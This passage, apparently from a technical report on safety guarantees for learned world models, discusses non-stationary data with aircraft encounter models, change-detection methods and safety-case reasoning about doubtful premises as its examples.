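Nine months of radar data, from December 2007 to August 2008, can describe the airspace only as it was then. Kochenderfer and colleagues replaced earlier models partly because traffic and airspace structure had changed, and partly because those models allowed only one turn and one change in climb rate per encounter. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Airspace Encounter Models Overview* lists a 2018 second version of their model. The previous European model was designed in 1999 and later updated to reflect new altitude rules and data from 2006. Dean and colleagues built its replacement from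 over 12 million flight hours recorded between 2015 and 2018.

Some pilots in both teams' records had been following advice from TCAS, an earlier collision-avoidance system, so their behavior would not represent encounters without it. Kochenderfer and colleagues could not identify these responses and left them in, expecting little bias because American pilots seldom followed the advice. In Europe, some aircraft had transmitted a message when TCAS gave advice, and Dean and colleagues used these messages to remove the pilots' responses.

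The European model for safety studies counts every recorded encounter with a horizontal miss of less than half a nautical mile as a miss of less than 500 feet. Dean and colleagues based this on the premise that only luck had kept these aircraft farther apart. This gives the model many more dangerous cases, but it could misrepresent them if pilots had seen each other and steered away.

EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organization, used this model to compare ACAS Xa with TCAS II in its *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022). The simulated encounters represented about thirty billion flight hours. When pilots followed the advice, ACAS Xa provided a 16% to 24% greater safety benefit, and it gave about 60% fewer instructions to climb or descend. TCAS II did better in some cases, including encounters between 5,000 and 13,500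 feet when both aircraft carried a collision-avoidance system.

Thirty billion hours is 2,500 times the flying time in the radar data. The extra hours reduce the simulation's random error, but they add no information about real pilots.

The traffic data came from 2015 and 2016, plus one day in 2018. EUROCONTROL considered them still relevant in 2022 because the pandemic had kept total traffic at a similar level. Similar traffic levels are weak support for stationary transitions, since procedures and pilots' habits can change while the number of flights stays the same. EUROCONTROL recommended accepting ACAS Xa for European use, but also monitoring it in service to find risks missing from the simulated encounters.

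### How the three fields handle doubt

| | Floods in the United States | Bank losses | Aircraft encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to supply evidence | Engineers who believe that floods are changing | The bank, once it has five exceptions | The organizations assessing a system before its approval |
| Were error rates available? | Trend studies rarely reported their power | Yes, for models with exceptions on 2% to 5% of days | The validation compared frequencies and gave no power for a test of the Markov premise |
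| Response to doubt | Exclude the river from the standard method, or justify a model that includes change | Raise the capital requirement and improve the model | Add variables, collect new radar data and monitor the system in service |

Banking has the clearest rule, partly because banks collect evidence quickly. A river has a 1% chance of exceeding its 100-year flood each year, and a bank with an accurate model has a 1% chance of an exception each day. The bank's backtest uses 250 daily outcomes, and collecting that many yearly outcomes at one river would take 250 years. If the true chance of such a flood were 2% a year, the 1% estimate would still have a 44% chance of a green result. Engineers can combine records from many rivers, but neighboring rivers often flood in the same storm, so 250 rivers do not provide 250 independent outcomes a year.

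Long use without a disaster is also weaker evidence for a model than it may seem, because other protections can hide its errors. A bank that multiplies its value at risk by three may survive with a model that is badly wrong. Air traffic controllers keep most aircraft far enough apart that a collision-avoidance system doesn't have to act, and pilots often see each other in time to avoid a collision. These protections are good reasons to consider the whole arrangement safe, but they make it harder to learn whether the model's premises are true.

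Experience with a model also supports it less when the system or its users change. Kochenderfer and colleagues warned that their data contained few, if any, unmanned aircraft. They expected the model to remain suitable for the types of encounter that occur if controllers treated unmanned aircraft like others and the unmanned aircraft responded in the same way as others. Otherwise, the model would need adjustment. Fourteen years later, Dean and colleagues still had no recorded encounters with remotely piloted aircraft for their European model. They gave the simulated aircraft suitable speeds, climb rates and flight patterns, and assumed, until real data became available, that such aircraft would get into close encounters in much the same way as crewed aircraft.

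## What can support a premise that tests cannot settle

The robot's operators cannot use their log to show that next month's transition law will match last month's. The designers of the European encounter model have the same kind of gap in their data. The operators can still argue for the premise from how the system works, arrange the system so that the premise holds, replace the premise with a weaker one, or watch for it to fail.

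### Knowledge of how the system works

Mechanics gives good reasons for some state descriptions. According to Newton's laws, an object's motion depends on its current position and velocity and on the forces acting on it. This is why the log of positions lacked the Markov property in the example of slow and fast robots on a loop. Once the log includes velocity, mechanics implies that the robot's earlier movements add nothing to a prediction of its motion.

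The formula for stopping distance, v²/(2μg), adds another variable, the friction μ between tire and floor, to speed v and the acceleration due to gravity g. A robot moving at 2 meters per second needs 0.34 meters to stop if μ is 0.6, and 0.68 meters if a wet floor halves the friction. An engineer who knows this formula would ask for a moisture sensor even if the log contained no wet visit, whereas a test on that log could not show that the sensor was needed. The formula does not cover the person who steps into the aisle.

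People who know an application can judge some premises much more easily than others. Ryabko, who leaves the choice of assumptions to them, gives independence as a good example, because they can often tell whether the application produces independent data. He considers mixing conditions hard to assess even informally. For example, a warehouse manager may know whether two robots share a corridor, but not whether the α-mixing coefficients add up to less than 5.

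An engineer can use the manager's knowledge of how long things such as leaks last. Suppose the maintenance team repairs every leak within two days, and the robot makes about 333 visits to the junction a day. A wet spell then lasts at most about 670 visits, which limits how long the leak can link one collision to another. The engineer might never have found that limit from the log, since a third of records contain no wet visit. The limit covers only leaks, and it holds only if the team keeps to its schedule.

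Expert judgment is itself poorly tested. If an engineer states limits on future change and is 99% sure of each, she would need a record of about 300 independent limits with no failures to show with 95% confidence that her limits fail at most 1% of the time. Hardly anyone has such a record for claims about warehouses, and judgments like EUROCONTROL's about its older traffic data come up too rarely to build one. A judgment deserves more trust if it rests on a mechanism that other people can check. The stopping-distance formula therefore deserves more trust than the assumption that staff will keep their habits, because people can check the formula on a wet test floor in an afternoon but cannot check the assumption in advance.

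### Making the premise true

Operators can sometimes enforce a premise. If they freeze the robot's software, they remove one cause of change in the transition law, but the staff, the delivery schedule and the other machines in the building can still change. The software will also need security updates eventually, and after each one the old log supports the guarantee only if the update leaves the robot's behavior unchanged.

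Resetting the robot before each delivery helps with mixing. The operators can come close to the restarts that Kueffner and colleagues assume by sending the robot to its dock, clearing its memory and charging its battery, so that nothing about the robot carries over to the next delivery. The warehouse does not reset, though, so a puddle can affect many deliveries in a row.

The operators can also restrict the conditions in which the robot works. In the earlier example, a robot that always approaches fast collides on 2.45% of visits, because its collision rate is 0.5% on a dry floor but 20% on the tenth of visits when the floor is wet. Now suppose the operators add a moisture sensor and make the robot stop whenever the sensor reports water. If the sensor misses 5% of wet floors, the collision rate per crossing falls to

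(0.9 × 0.005 + 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.2) / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.05) ≈ 0.61%.

If the sensor deteriorates and misses half of the wet floors, the rate rises to about 1.5%. With the sensor, the guarantee depends differently on how often the floor is wet, and it also depends on how well the sensor works. This is an improvement because the operators can test the sensor whenever they like. If they wet the floor 300 times and the sensor detects the water every time, they can be 95% confident that it misses at most 1% of floors like those.

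The American flood guidelines also restrict their scope, but an engineer still has to build the bridge when the river falls outside it, whereas the operators can switch the robot off. Enforcement works best where stopping is safe and inexpensive. It works only for conditions that somebody has specified and a sensor or rule can detect.

### Assuming less

If the operators cannot defend the premise that the transition law never changes, they can assume instead that it changes only a little. Suppose that at every step, each event's probability under the real law is within η (eta) of its probability under the certificate's law. How much can this difference alter the chance of harm over H steps?

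If the model and the real warehouse start in the same state and follow the same policy, one can pair their random draws so that, whenever their states match, they move to the same next state with probability at least 1 − η. Their states therefore match for all H steps with probability at least (1 − η)^H, and in that case either both runs contain a collision or neither does. The chance of a collision thus differs between them by at most 1 − (1 − η)^H, which is never more than H × η.

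With H = 100 and η = 0.0001, the chance of harm shifts by at most one percentage point. The bound has the same form as the one Dalrymple and colleagues sketched for an imperfect world model. *A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations* (2024), a paper on how closely two probabilistic models match, proves a tighter version that counts only the steps before a run reaches its goal or fails. If deliveries may take 100 steps but take 40 on average, the shift is at most 0.4 percentage points.

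The phrase "changes by at most η per step" is easy to misread. The bound of H × η requires the real law to stay within η of the certificate's law throughout. If η instead limits the change from each step to the next, the gaps can accumulate, reaching 2η at the second step and 100η at the hundredth. Their sum is η × H(H + 1)/2, so the same numbers give a bound of about 50 percentage points instead of one. (Multiplying the probabilities of staying together, instead of adding the gaps, reduces this to about 40.)

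The possible error also depends on the time between the recording and the delivery. *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs* (2020) proves that if a system's transition law and rewards change by limited amounts from one period to the next, the value of a fixed policy changes by at most a constant amount per period. The possible error therefore grows in proportion to the time elapsed.

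#### The η at which the guarantee fails

The operators can also calculate how large η can be before the guarantee fails. The certificate's worst case for a delivery with ten passages through the junction is 12.2%, and the specification allows 15%. If only the law at the junction can change, H is 10, and the guarantee holds as long as 10 × η is at most 2.8 points, so the break-even η is 0.28 percentage points. The direct calculation for the equivalence margin gave 0.32 points. The bound is slightly too strict because it counts an extra collision even when one of the other nine passages is already unsafe.

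Suppose the 10,000 visits were recorded over 30 days and the certificate needs to hold for 90 more. The average collision rate in the log describes the middle of the recording, around day 15, which is 105 days before the certificate ends. If the rate rises steadily by more than about 0.003 points a day, the total increase over those 105 days will exceed the 0.32-point margin and the guarantee will fail.

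The operators cannot tell from the log whether the drift is that slow. With 50 collisions in each half, they could rule out only changes larger than 0.33 points between the halves, whose midpoints are 15 days apart. A change of 0.33 points over 15 days is a drift of 0.022 points a day, about seven times the break-even value. At that rate, the drift would have used up the margin by the last day of the recording.

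So η needs an argument from outside the log. Suppose the manufacturer has tested robots on new and fully worn tires and found that wear raised the collision rate by a total of 0.3 points. If tires last at least a year and the effect builds up evenly, wear adds less than 0.001 points a day. The even build-up is a guess, but it does not matter here because the whole effect is less than 0.32 points. A limit on the total change is often easier to defend than a limit on its speed. The operators still need a separate argument for every other cause of change, and the limits have to add up to less than the margin.

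A limit on speed also excludes sudden changes. *Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes, a Worst-Case Approach using Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) assumes that transitions and rewards "do not evolve arbitrarily fast over time" and calls this realistic. It is realistic for tire wear but not for a burst pipe. If the probability that a sudden change starts is at most q at each step, the operators can replace H × η with H × (η + q). After 10,000 visits without a new regime, the rule of three limits q to 3 in 10,000 per visit, which adds 0.3 percentage points for a delivery with ten passages. But this covers only the delivery during which the change starts, not later deliveries that begin under the new law before anybody has noticed the change.

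### Watching for a change

The CUSUM test described earlier looks back over a finished record. The CUSUM chart that Page published in 1954 works on each observation as it arrives, and people who monitor surgeons use it for the same kind of yes-or-no outcome as the robot's collisions. *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart* gives the scores for such outcomes. The operators choose a normal collision rate, 1%, and a rate they want to catch, 1.6%, which is roughly where the risk per delivery reaches 15%. They then follow these steps:

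1. Start a running score at zero.
2. After each collision, add ln(0.016/0.010), or 0.47. After each safe passage, add ln(0.984/0.990), which is about −0.006.
3. If the score falls below zero, set it back to zero.
4. Raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold.

While the rate is 1%, the score tends to fall. After the rate rises to 1.6%, the score gains 0.00154 per visit on average. This average gain is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the distributions at the two rates. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021), a review of the field, describes this divergence as governing the trade-off between detection delay and false alarms.

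*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), which applies the theory to language models that start to make things up, explains the standard approximation for the delay. Each observation after the change supplies an average amount of evidence equal to the KL divergence, and a detector that may raise one false alarm per γ observations must collect ln γ units before it stops. In that application each token supplies about 3.5 units, so a detector with one false alarm per 100 tokens needs little more than one token. A visit to the junction supplies 0.00154. If the operators accept one false alarm per 100,000 visits on average, the approximation gives

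ln(100,000) / 0.00154 ≈ 7,500 visits,

with about 120 collisions in the meantime.

#### Checking the approximation

For this robot, the approximation is far too pessimistic. It becomes accurate as false alarms become extremely rare, but when the change is small, it can be far off even at low false-alarm rates. Moustakides, Polunchenko and Tartakovsky (2009), in *Numerical Comparison of Cusum and Shiryaev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting Changes in Distributions*, calculated the actual delays for a shift in the mean of a bell curve. The table compares these delays with the approximation, for one false alarm per 10,000 observations. The actual delays are averages for the least favorable time of change.

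| Shift, in standard deviations | Approximate delay | Actual delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 15 |
| 0.5 | 74 | 49 |
| 0.1 | 1,842 | 605 |
| 0.01 | 184,000 | 5,637 |

The rise from 1% to 1.6% is a shift of about 0.06 standard deviations, so one should expect a large error. *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) shows where the error comes from. A threshold of b guarantees more than e^b observations between false alarms on average, so ln(100,000), or 11.5, is a safe threshold. But it is much higher than necessary, because the robot's chart would then raise a false alarm only about once in 90 million visits.

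*Online change-point detection for a transient change* (Noonan, 2021) gives a more accurate formula for the time between false alarms. For one false alarm per 100,000 visits, the formula gives a threshold of about 4.8. The average delay is then about 2,600 visits, with 41 collisions instead of 120. At 333 visits a day, the operators would learn of the change after about eight days and have a false alarm about every ten months.

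About 26 of those 41 collisions would have happened at the old rate, and whether the other 15 are acceptable depends on how much harm a collision does. The chart is good support for the guarantee if a collision dents a box, but it is nearly useless if a collision can kill someone, because a score that starts at zero needs at least 11 collisions to reach 4.8, however bad the change is.

#### Getting an earlier warning

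The operators can detect a rise in collisions sooner by monitoring something that happens more often. Suppose the robot has to brake hard on 10% of visits, and the share rises to 16% when the collision rate rises to 1.6%. A chart of hard braking with the same rate of false alarms would take about 370 visits to detect the change, and about six collisions would happen in that time. The improvement depends on a new premise, that whatever causes more collisions also causes more hard braking. A fault in the brakes might cause more collisions but less hard braking.

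Hospitals have the same difficulty with rare events. *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care* considers a complication that affects 1.25% of patients. A hospital with seven relevant patients has a 92% chance of seeing no complications, and still an 84% chance if the odds of a complication double. A small warehouse could pool its record with others to get more visits, but a change confined to one warehouse would then be harder to see.

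Small changes are also hard to detect. If the collision rate rose from 1% to 1.2%, the score on the robot's collision chart would still tend to fall, and an alarm would take roughly 14,000 visits. This delay is tolerable because 1.2% is inside the certificate's interval. A chart designed for a smaller change would detect this rise sooner, but even smaller changes would still be hard to detect. *A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models* (2026) proves that, for changes in a mean, a detector can catch every fixed change with a delay that grows only with the logarithm of the time between false alarms, but that this guarantee gets worse without limit as the change shrinks.

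Some changes end before anyone detects them. If a leak raises the collision rate to 6%, the chart takes about 220 visits and 13 collisions on average to detect the change. Wet spells last about 1,100 visits on average in the earlier example, but nearly one in five ends within 220. Noonan compares detectors built for temporary changes, and the practical ones require the operators to know roughly how long a change will last, which again takes knowledge of the warehouse.

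A chart also depends on premises, because its false-alarm rate is correct only if visits are independent and the normal rate is 1%. If the normal rate had been 1.2% all along, the chart would raise an alarm about every 14,000 visits even though nothing had changed. After a few of these alarms, the operators might start to ignore the chart.

#### Betting against the premise

A *conformal test martingale* does not require knowing the normal rate. *Retrain or not retrain* (Vovk, Petej and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a gambler who starts with a capital of 1 and bets that the data have changed. Each new observation gets a score for how unusual it is, such as the error of a prediction. The method then ranks this score among all the scores so far and converts the rank to a number between 0 and 1, breaking ties at random. If the observations are exchangeable, meaning every order is equally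 likely, these numbers are independent and uniformly distributed, whatever law produced the data.

The gambler bets against that uniformity. One bet multiplies the capital by 1.4 when the number is 0.1 and by 0.6 when it is 0.9. Under exchangeability every such bet is fair, so the capital has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100. If the operators raise an alarm at 100, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most 1%, however long they run the test. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) recommends this kind of test for monitoring learning systems in use.

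Vovk and colleagues tried the test on a change from white to red wine. They trained models to predict a wine's quality rating from its measured properties, calibrated the test on 1,000 white wines and then switched to red. With the alarm threshold set at 100, the median delay was 55 wines when the score was the signed prediction error of a neural network. When the score was the absolute error of another model, the median delay was 720 wines, and in at least a quarter of those runs no alarm came within 1,000 red wines. The guarantee against false alarms was the same in both cases, so it cannot be used to predict how quickly a test will detect a change.

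The quickest score, with a median delay of 29, ignored the quality ratings and measured only how far each wine was from those in the training data. That test detects unfamiliar inputs, but Vovk and colleagues note that a model that predicts well on them may not need retraining. Similarly, new orders that send the robot to different aisles would set off a test on its positions without affecting the robot's guarantee.

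The operators also cannot feed the whole log into such a test. Even if the law never changes, successive positions of a robot are not exchangeable, because the robot moves from each position to a nearby one. The operators have to test only the outcomes of taking one action in one state. The Markov property and a constant law make those outcomes independent draws, so an alarm may mean that either premise has failed.

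The gambler also loses money while nothing changes, so after a long quiet period the capital may be tiny and take a long time to recover once a change occurs. Vovk and colleagues therefore compare the current capital with its earlier values, as CUSUM does. This limits how often false alarms occur, but not the chance of ever having one. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026) show in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* that the delay can still grow with the square root of the average time between false alarms, while the best achievable delay grows only with its logarithm. For the original test, the delay can grow in proportion to how long the system ran before the change.

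Their remedy is to start a new gambler at every observation and add up their capital. A gambler who starts near the change has no old losses to recover. Given suitable bets, and scores that the method learns from the data, the detection delay approaches the theoretical optimum as the change comes later and later. In one of their simulations, with fixed scores, the new method detected the latest change they tried about 350 times faster than the original did. The change has to come late because the test learns what is normal from the data before it. If a change comes early, most of the data soon comes from the new law, which begins to look normal. The theory also assumes independent observations before and after a single abrupt change, so it does not cover slow drift.

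*Inductive Conformal Martingales for Change-Point Detection* (2017) found in simulations that conformal martingales detected changes about as quickly as classical detectors that had imprecise information about the distributions before and after the change. That is probably the fairer comparison for the operators, whose information is also imprecise.

### Models that verify themselves again

After a correct alarm, the operators know the old certificate is invalid but have no new one. Delgrange proposes world models that keep checking themselves. As the system learns, it would repeatedly estimate how much its model differs from the world, and a verifier would recalculate whether the policy still meets the specification. If the safety margin became too small, the verifier would reject risky updates or direct the system to collect more data. In his warehouse example, it would mark the rarely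 used shortcut as uncertified until the model had enough data about forklifts there. If a corridor were blocked, a language model would write a new model of the warehouse as a program, and the verifier would check it.

This is a research agenda, and Delgrange names several difficulties. The generated programs may be inconsistent, repeated verification may be too slow, and drift in the model's simplified states or in the specification can amplify errors. He suggests building on methods that accept a new policy only if it is an improvement under every model compatible with the data. But deciding which models are compatible requires a confidence set, which needs the same premises, now applied to the recent data.

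Recent data are also scarce. Suppose the operators find out that the law changed 1,000 visits ago and that there have been 16 collisions since. The 99% interval for the new rate extends to about 2.9%, and the worst case for a delivery is about 25%. If the model re-verified itself at that point, the robot would rightly fail certification and would have to stop or drive more slowly while it collected more data. Using the old data to narrow the interval would require assuming that the change was small.

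Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025) built and tested a more limited version in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*. Their simulated robots are not given the friction, mass or gravity of their surroundings. A neural network trained beforehand on a million transitions infers the current dynamics from recent transitions. Before the robot acts, a shield predicts where each of several possible actions would lead. It adds a margin for the usual size of its prediction errors and blocks the actions that come too close to a hazard. The margin grows or shrinks as new errors come in.

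Kwon and colleagues varied the hidden parameters between 0.3 and 1.7 during training, then tested values from 0.15 to 0.3 and from 1.7 to 2.5, with more obstacles. The shield combined with safety-oriented training balanced performance and safety better than six existing methods, even though those methods received the true hidden parameters. This is good evidence that a system can adapt to some conditions outside its data. But the parameters changed only between runs, so the results do not show how well the shield works when friction changes during a run.

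Kwon and colleagues' theorem assumes that the prediction error stays within the margin with probability at least 1 − δ. It concludes that the long-run share of unsafe steps is at most δ + ε̄(1 − δ), where ε̄ is a number between 0 and 1 that allows for moments when the robot has no safe action. If ε̄ is 1, the bound is 100% and guarantees nothing. If ε̄ is 0 and δ is 2%, the setting in the experiments, the theorem still permits 20 unsafe steps in every thousand. Because the margin adjusts only after errors have occurred, the assumption is most likely to fail just after a sudden change, when the robot most needs the shield. Kwon and colleagues warn of "false confidence" if the dynamics are more extreme than the training data, and recommend the shield as one layer of protection among several.

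## How a safety case should present its premises

The robot's operators eventually have to convince somebody else that the robot is safe, whether they rely on a shield, a monitor or an argument about tire wear. They usually do this with a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A guarantee on a learned model can be part of that evidence, and the operators have to decide how to present the premises it depends on.

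### How safety cases record assumptions

Many engineers draw their safety cases in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). The diagram starts from a claim, called a goal, such as "the robot is acceptably safe in this warehouse". Lines connect this goal to narrower goals, and connect those goals to evidence. An assumption appears in an oval marked with an A, attached to the goal or reasoning step that needs it. By convention, an assumption comes without supporting evidence. If an oval contains "the collision rate does not change", a reader can see that the guarantee depends on this assumption, but not how likely it is to be true or what happens if it is false.

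Engineers can add that information in a second argument. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (Diemert, Shortt and Weber, 2024) describes "assurance claim points", which are marks on the links of a GSN diagram. Each mark leads to a separate argument for trusting that link, so the main diagram stays readable. A recent variant, the operational claim point, leads to an argument that the case remains valid while the system is in use.

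Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby proposed a stricter method in *Assurance 2.0* (2020). A case in this style consists of claims, arguments and evidence, and assumptions go into "side claims" that help to justify a step of the argument (*Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP*, 2024). Engineers also search for *defeaters*, which are reasons why a claim, argument or piece of evidence could be wrong, and record how they dealt with each one. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) explains that they do this because the people who judge evidence and assumptions make mistakes and tend to favor what they already believe.

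Under Assurance 2.0, a claim with an open defeater counts as unsupported, and so does every claim above it. "The collision rate may rise next month" is a defeater of the robot's guarantee, and the operators cannot refute it from the log. They have to change the robot, weaken the claim, or openly accept the defeater as a residual doubt and assess the risk.

A passed test may not refute a defeater either. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 10% chance that the collision rate drifted from 0.8% to 1.2% during the recording, and a 90% chance that it stayed constant. The operators' drift test misses such a drift 48% of the time and passes a constant rate 95% of the time. After a pass, the assessor's probability of drift should fall to

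(0.10 × 0.48) / (0.10 × 0.48 + 0.90 × 0.95) ≈ 5.3%.

The doubt has only halved, so the operators should not mark the defeater as refuted.

Makers of automated vehicles also work under published standards, whose scope Salako and Muhammad summarize. ISO 26262 deals with hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems, and ISO 21448 with functions that are inadequate even though nothing is broken. ISO/PAS 8800 adapts both to AI, and ANSI/UL 4600 provides a structure for examining the evidence behind safety claims about autonomous products. A false premise about the world fits ISO 21448 better than ISO 26262, because the collision rate can rise while every component works as designed.

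### Adding up the doubt

Suppose the permitted error δ of the robot's certificate is 0.1%, and the certificate needs three premises: the collision rate does not change, the recorded state carries all the relevant history, and conditions in use match those in the log. An assessor gives each premise a 2% chance of being false. If all three are true, the conclusion can be false only because the sample was unrepresentative. The doubt about the conclusion is therefore at most

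2% + 2% + 2% + 0.1% = 6.1%.

Collecting more data of the same kind would barely reduce this figure. To cut δ to 0.01% without widening the confidence interval, the operators would need about 40% more visits, and the total would fall only from 6.1% to 6.01%. A longer log would also give the tests of the first two premises more power, but it cannot reduce the doubt about the future.

Adding the doubts does not require the premises to be independent. If they are, the doubt is 5.97%, almost the same as the sum. If one event, such as a new manager reorganizing the warehouse, would make all three false, the doubt could be as low as 2.1%. It could be lower if a false premise sometimes leaves the conclusion true.

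The addition requires a complete list of premises, since a missing premise adds nothing to the total, however doubtful it is. It also combines the 2% figures, which are degrees of belief, with δ, which is the frequency with which the procedure fails over many data collections. To add them, the assessor has to adopt δ as a degree of belief about this particular log, and the 2% figures must already take the results of any tests into account.

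#### From doubt to the chance of harm

Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, show how doubt about a claim affects the probability of failure. Suppose an expert has doubt x about the claim that a system fails on at most a fraction y of demands. If the claim is true, the chance of failure on the next demand is at most y, and if it is false, the chance could be as high as 1. Overall it is at most

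(1 − x) × y + x = x + y − xy.

For the robot, y is the 15% worst case for a delivery and x is 6.1%, so the bound is about 20%. The doubt adds about a third to the certified figure. If the certified figure were instead at most one collision in a million deliveries, the bound would still be about 6.1%, or 61,000 times that figure. The stronger the guarantee, the more the result depends on the premises. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues calculate that an expert who wants to use a failure probability of 1 in 1,000 on this basis needs 99.91% confidence that the true value is below 1 in 10,000.

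Successful operation can lower the bound quickly. In one example, an expert is 99% confident that the failure probability is below 0.0005. The bound is about 0.0105 before any tests and 0.00057 after 50 demands without a failure, because a system that usually fails would almost certainly have failed by then. But this assumes that the tests represent real use and that testers notice every failure. Fifty successes this month do not help if the expert's doubt is about next month's conditions.

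### Doubt in an AI safety case

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, applied Assurance 2.0 to a published template for arguing that an advanced AI model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. One claim in the template is that, if a new kind of attack appeared that nobody could have tested for in advance, the developer would detect it and take the model offline within seven days: one day to detect the attack, five to revise the safety case and one to switch the model off.

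For illustration, Barrett and colleagues gave these three steps confidences of 60%, 90% and 80%, and also assigned doubts to the side claims. The doubts added up to more than 100%, so the method guaranteed no confidence in the seven-day claim. Multiplying the confidences instead gave about 20%. To reach 95% by either method, each of the seven components in this small part of the case would need a confidence of about 99.3%. Barrett and colleagues expect that to be extremely difficult, and a complete safety case has many more components.

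Independence is listed as an assumption of both methods, but only multiplying the confidences requires it. The three steps share a budget and a team, so they could easily fail together. The sum of doubts would still be a valid upper limit on the overall doubt, though it may be far too pessimistic. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) presents a newer method that treats subclaims differently according to how independent and diverse they are.

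Barrett and colleagues also suggest adding "contextual doubt" to the Assurance 2.0 list of residual doubts, which covers reasoning and evidence. Contextual doubt is about outside conditions that the developer does not control. The premise that conditions in use will match the data is open to this kind of doubt. The main answer Barrett and colleagues give to such doubts is monitoring after release, but they note that a developer cannot be confident of detecting something unknown and cannot easily assess the risk of missing it. They suggest relying more on resilience, so that the system and its users can withstand a surprise.

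### Conservative Bayesian inference

Some reliability researchers, among them Bev Littlewood, Lorenzo Strigini, Peter Bishop and Xingyu Zhao, want to quantify doubt without inventing numbers. In their method, conservative Bayesian inference, an assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, such as "I am 90% confident that the failure probability is below 1 in 1,000". Many probability distributions fit such a limited statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least confidence in the system after the test results come in.

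Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, used this approach for the premise that test outcomes are independent. Their example is a nuclear plant's protection software, which should fail on at most 1 in 10,000 demands. The assessor allows a 5% chance that failures tend to cluster and a 5% chance that they tend to alternate with successes. As tests without failures accumulate, the assessor's confidence that the software meets this requirement at first rises almost as fast as if the tests were certainly independent, but then peaks and falls toward zero.

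A simplified case shows how confidence can fall after nothing but successes. Suppose the assessor considers three possibilities:

| Possibility | Failure probability | Outcomes | Initial belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good system | 1 in 20,000 | Independent | 60% |
| Bad system | 1 in 2,000 | Independent | 39% |
| Bad system | 1 in 2,000 | All tests have the same outcome | 1% |

After 10,000 successes, the assessor's confidence that the system is good rises from 60% to 97%, because a bad system would almost certainly have failed by then if the tests were independent. After 100,000 successes, it falls to 29%. Even a good system would pass that many independent tests only 0.7% of the time, while a bad system whose tests all have the same outcome would pass them 99.95% of the time. The best explanation of the record is now that the tests are not independent, a possibility to which the assessor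 had given only 1%.

The result depends heavily on the initial beliefs. If the assessor moves 10 of the 60 points to the possibility that the software has no faults, confidence after 100,000 successes is 91% instead of 29%. Salako and Zhao report a similar effect in preliminary work and acknowledge that obtaining such beliefs from experts is an open problem.

Their model also cannot represent a software update or a seasonal pattern. Salako and Muhammad, who extend the approach to software with two kinds of failure, say their results apply only between significant changes to the software or its environment. Researchers can extend such models to cover a change, but the assessor then has to state beliefs about the change too. So even an assessor who puts a number on one premise will probably state others as conditions without numbers.

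The word "conservative" also needs care, because the method gives the most pessimistic answer only for one statistical model and one set of beliefs. Another model can give a more pessimistic answer. In an example from Salako and Muhammad, software fails once after about 900 billion successes. An assessor who distinguishes the two kinds of failure then needs about a thousand times as many further successes to regain 95% confidence as one who does not.

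### Premises without numbers

The alternative is to state each premise as a condition and give it no probability. Most practitioners seem to prefer this. Diemert and colleagues interviewed 19 people who had worked on real safety cases, recruited through the researchers' own networks. The interviewees usually gained confidence in a safety case through review by colleagues, defeaters and checklists, and they had doubts about numerical methods.

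Diemert and colleagues also describe a study by Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway, who tried to reproduce the worked examples in several papers on numerical confidence. They mostly failed or got implausible results, and concluded that such methods need more validation before anyone uses them to decide whether to deploy a critical system. Bloomfield and Rushby do calculate probabilities in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (2024), but only as one of four ways to judge a case, alongside logical soundness, the search for defeaters and the residual risks. Barrett and colleagues report that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend the calculation mainly for less critical systems.

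Assigning numerical doubts to premises can also discourage engineers from looking for missing ones. An engineer who finds a fourth premise and gives it a 2% doubt raises the total doubt from 6.1% to 8.1%, while one who overlooks it reports the lower figure. Barrett and colleagues similarly note that thorough safety cases tend to receive less confidence because they contain more claims. Bloomfield and Rushby allow engineers to correct for this by hand, but the correction is subjective.

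People who favor assigning probabilities to premises can reply that a decision requires some view of how likely the premises are, even if nobody writes it down. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues describe an example from the licensing of the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in Britain. The software of its main protection system was supposed to fail on at most 1 in 10,000 demands, but experts could not agree that the evidence was strong enough. A review of the whole plant found that 1 in 1,000 would be enough, and the regulators accepted the system on that basis, although nobody had stated how confident they were in the new figure or how confident they needed to be. Statistical tests supported the figure, but only after the system had been licensed.

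The two positions are easier to reconcile if the operators calculate how much doubt about the premises they can accept, as they did with the break-even rate of change. Suppose they can accept a 20% chance of a collision per delivery. With a certified worst case of 15%, by the formula from Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, the most doubt they can accept is 0.05 / 0.85, or 5.9%. An assessor may be able to judge whether the premises are roughly that reliable. For the 1 in 1,000 claim above, the limit is only 0.09%. Nobody has a long enough record of judgments about the habits of warehouse staff to show that such judgments are wrong so rarely, so a guarantee that strong should not depend on one.

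### How to justify a world model

*The Singapore Consensus* (2025), a statement of research priorities from an international AI safety conference, defines verification as showing that a system meets its specification. It defines validation as ensuring that the specification and the finished system meet people's needs. Neither definition mentions the world model, which also needs to be checked against the real world.

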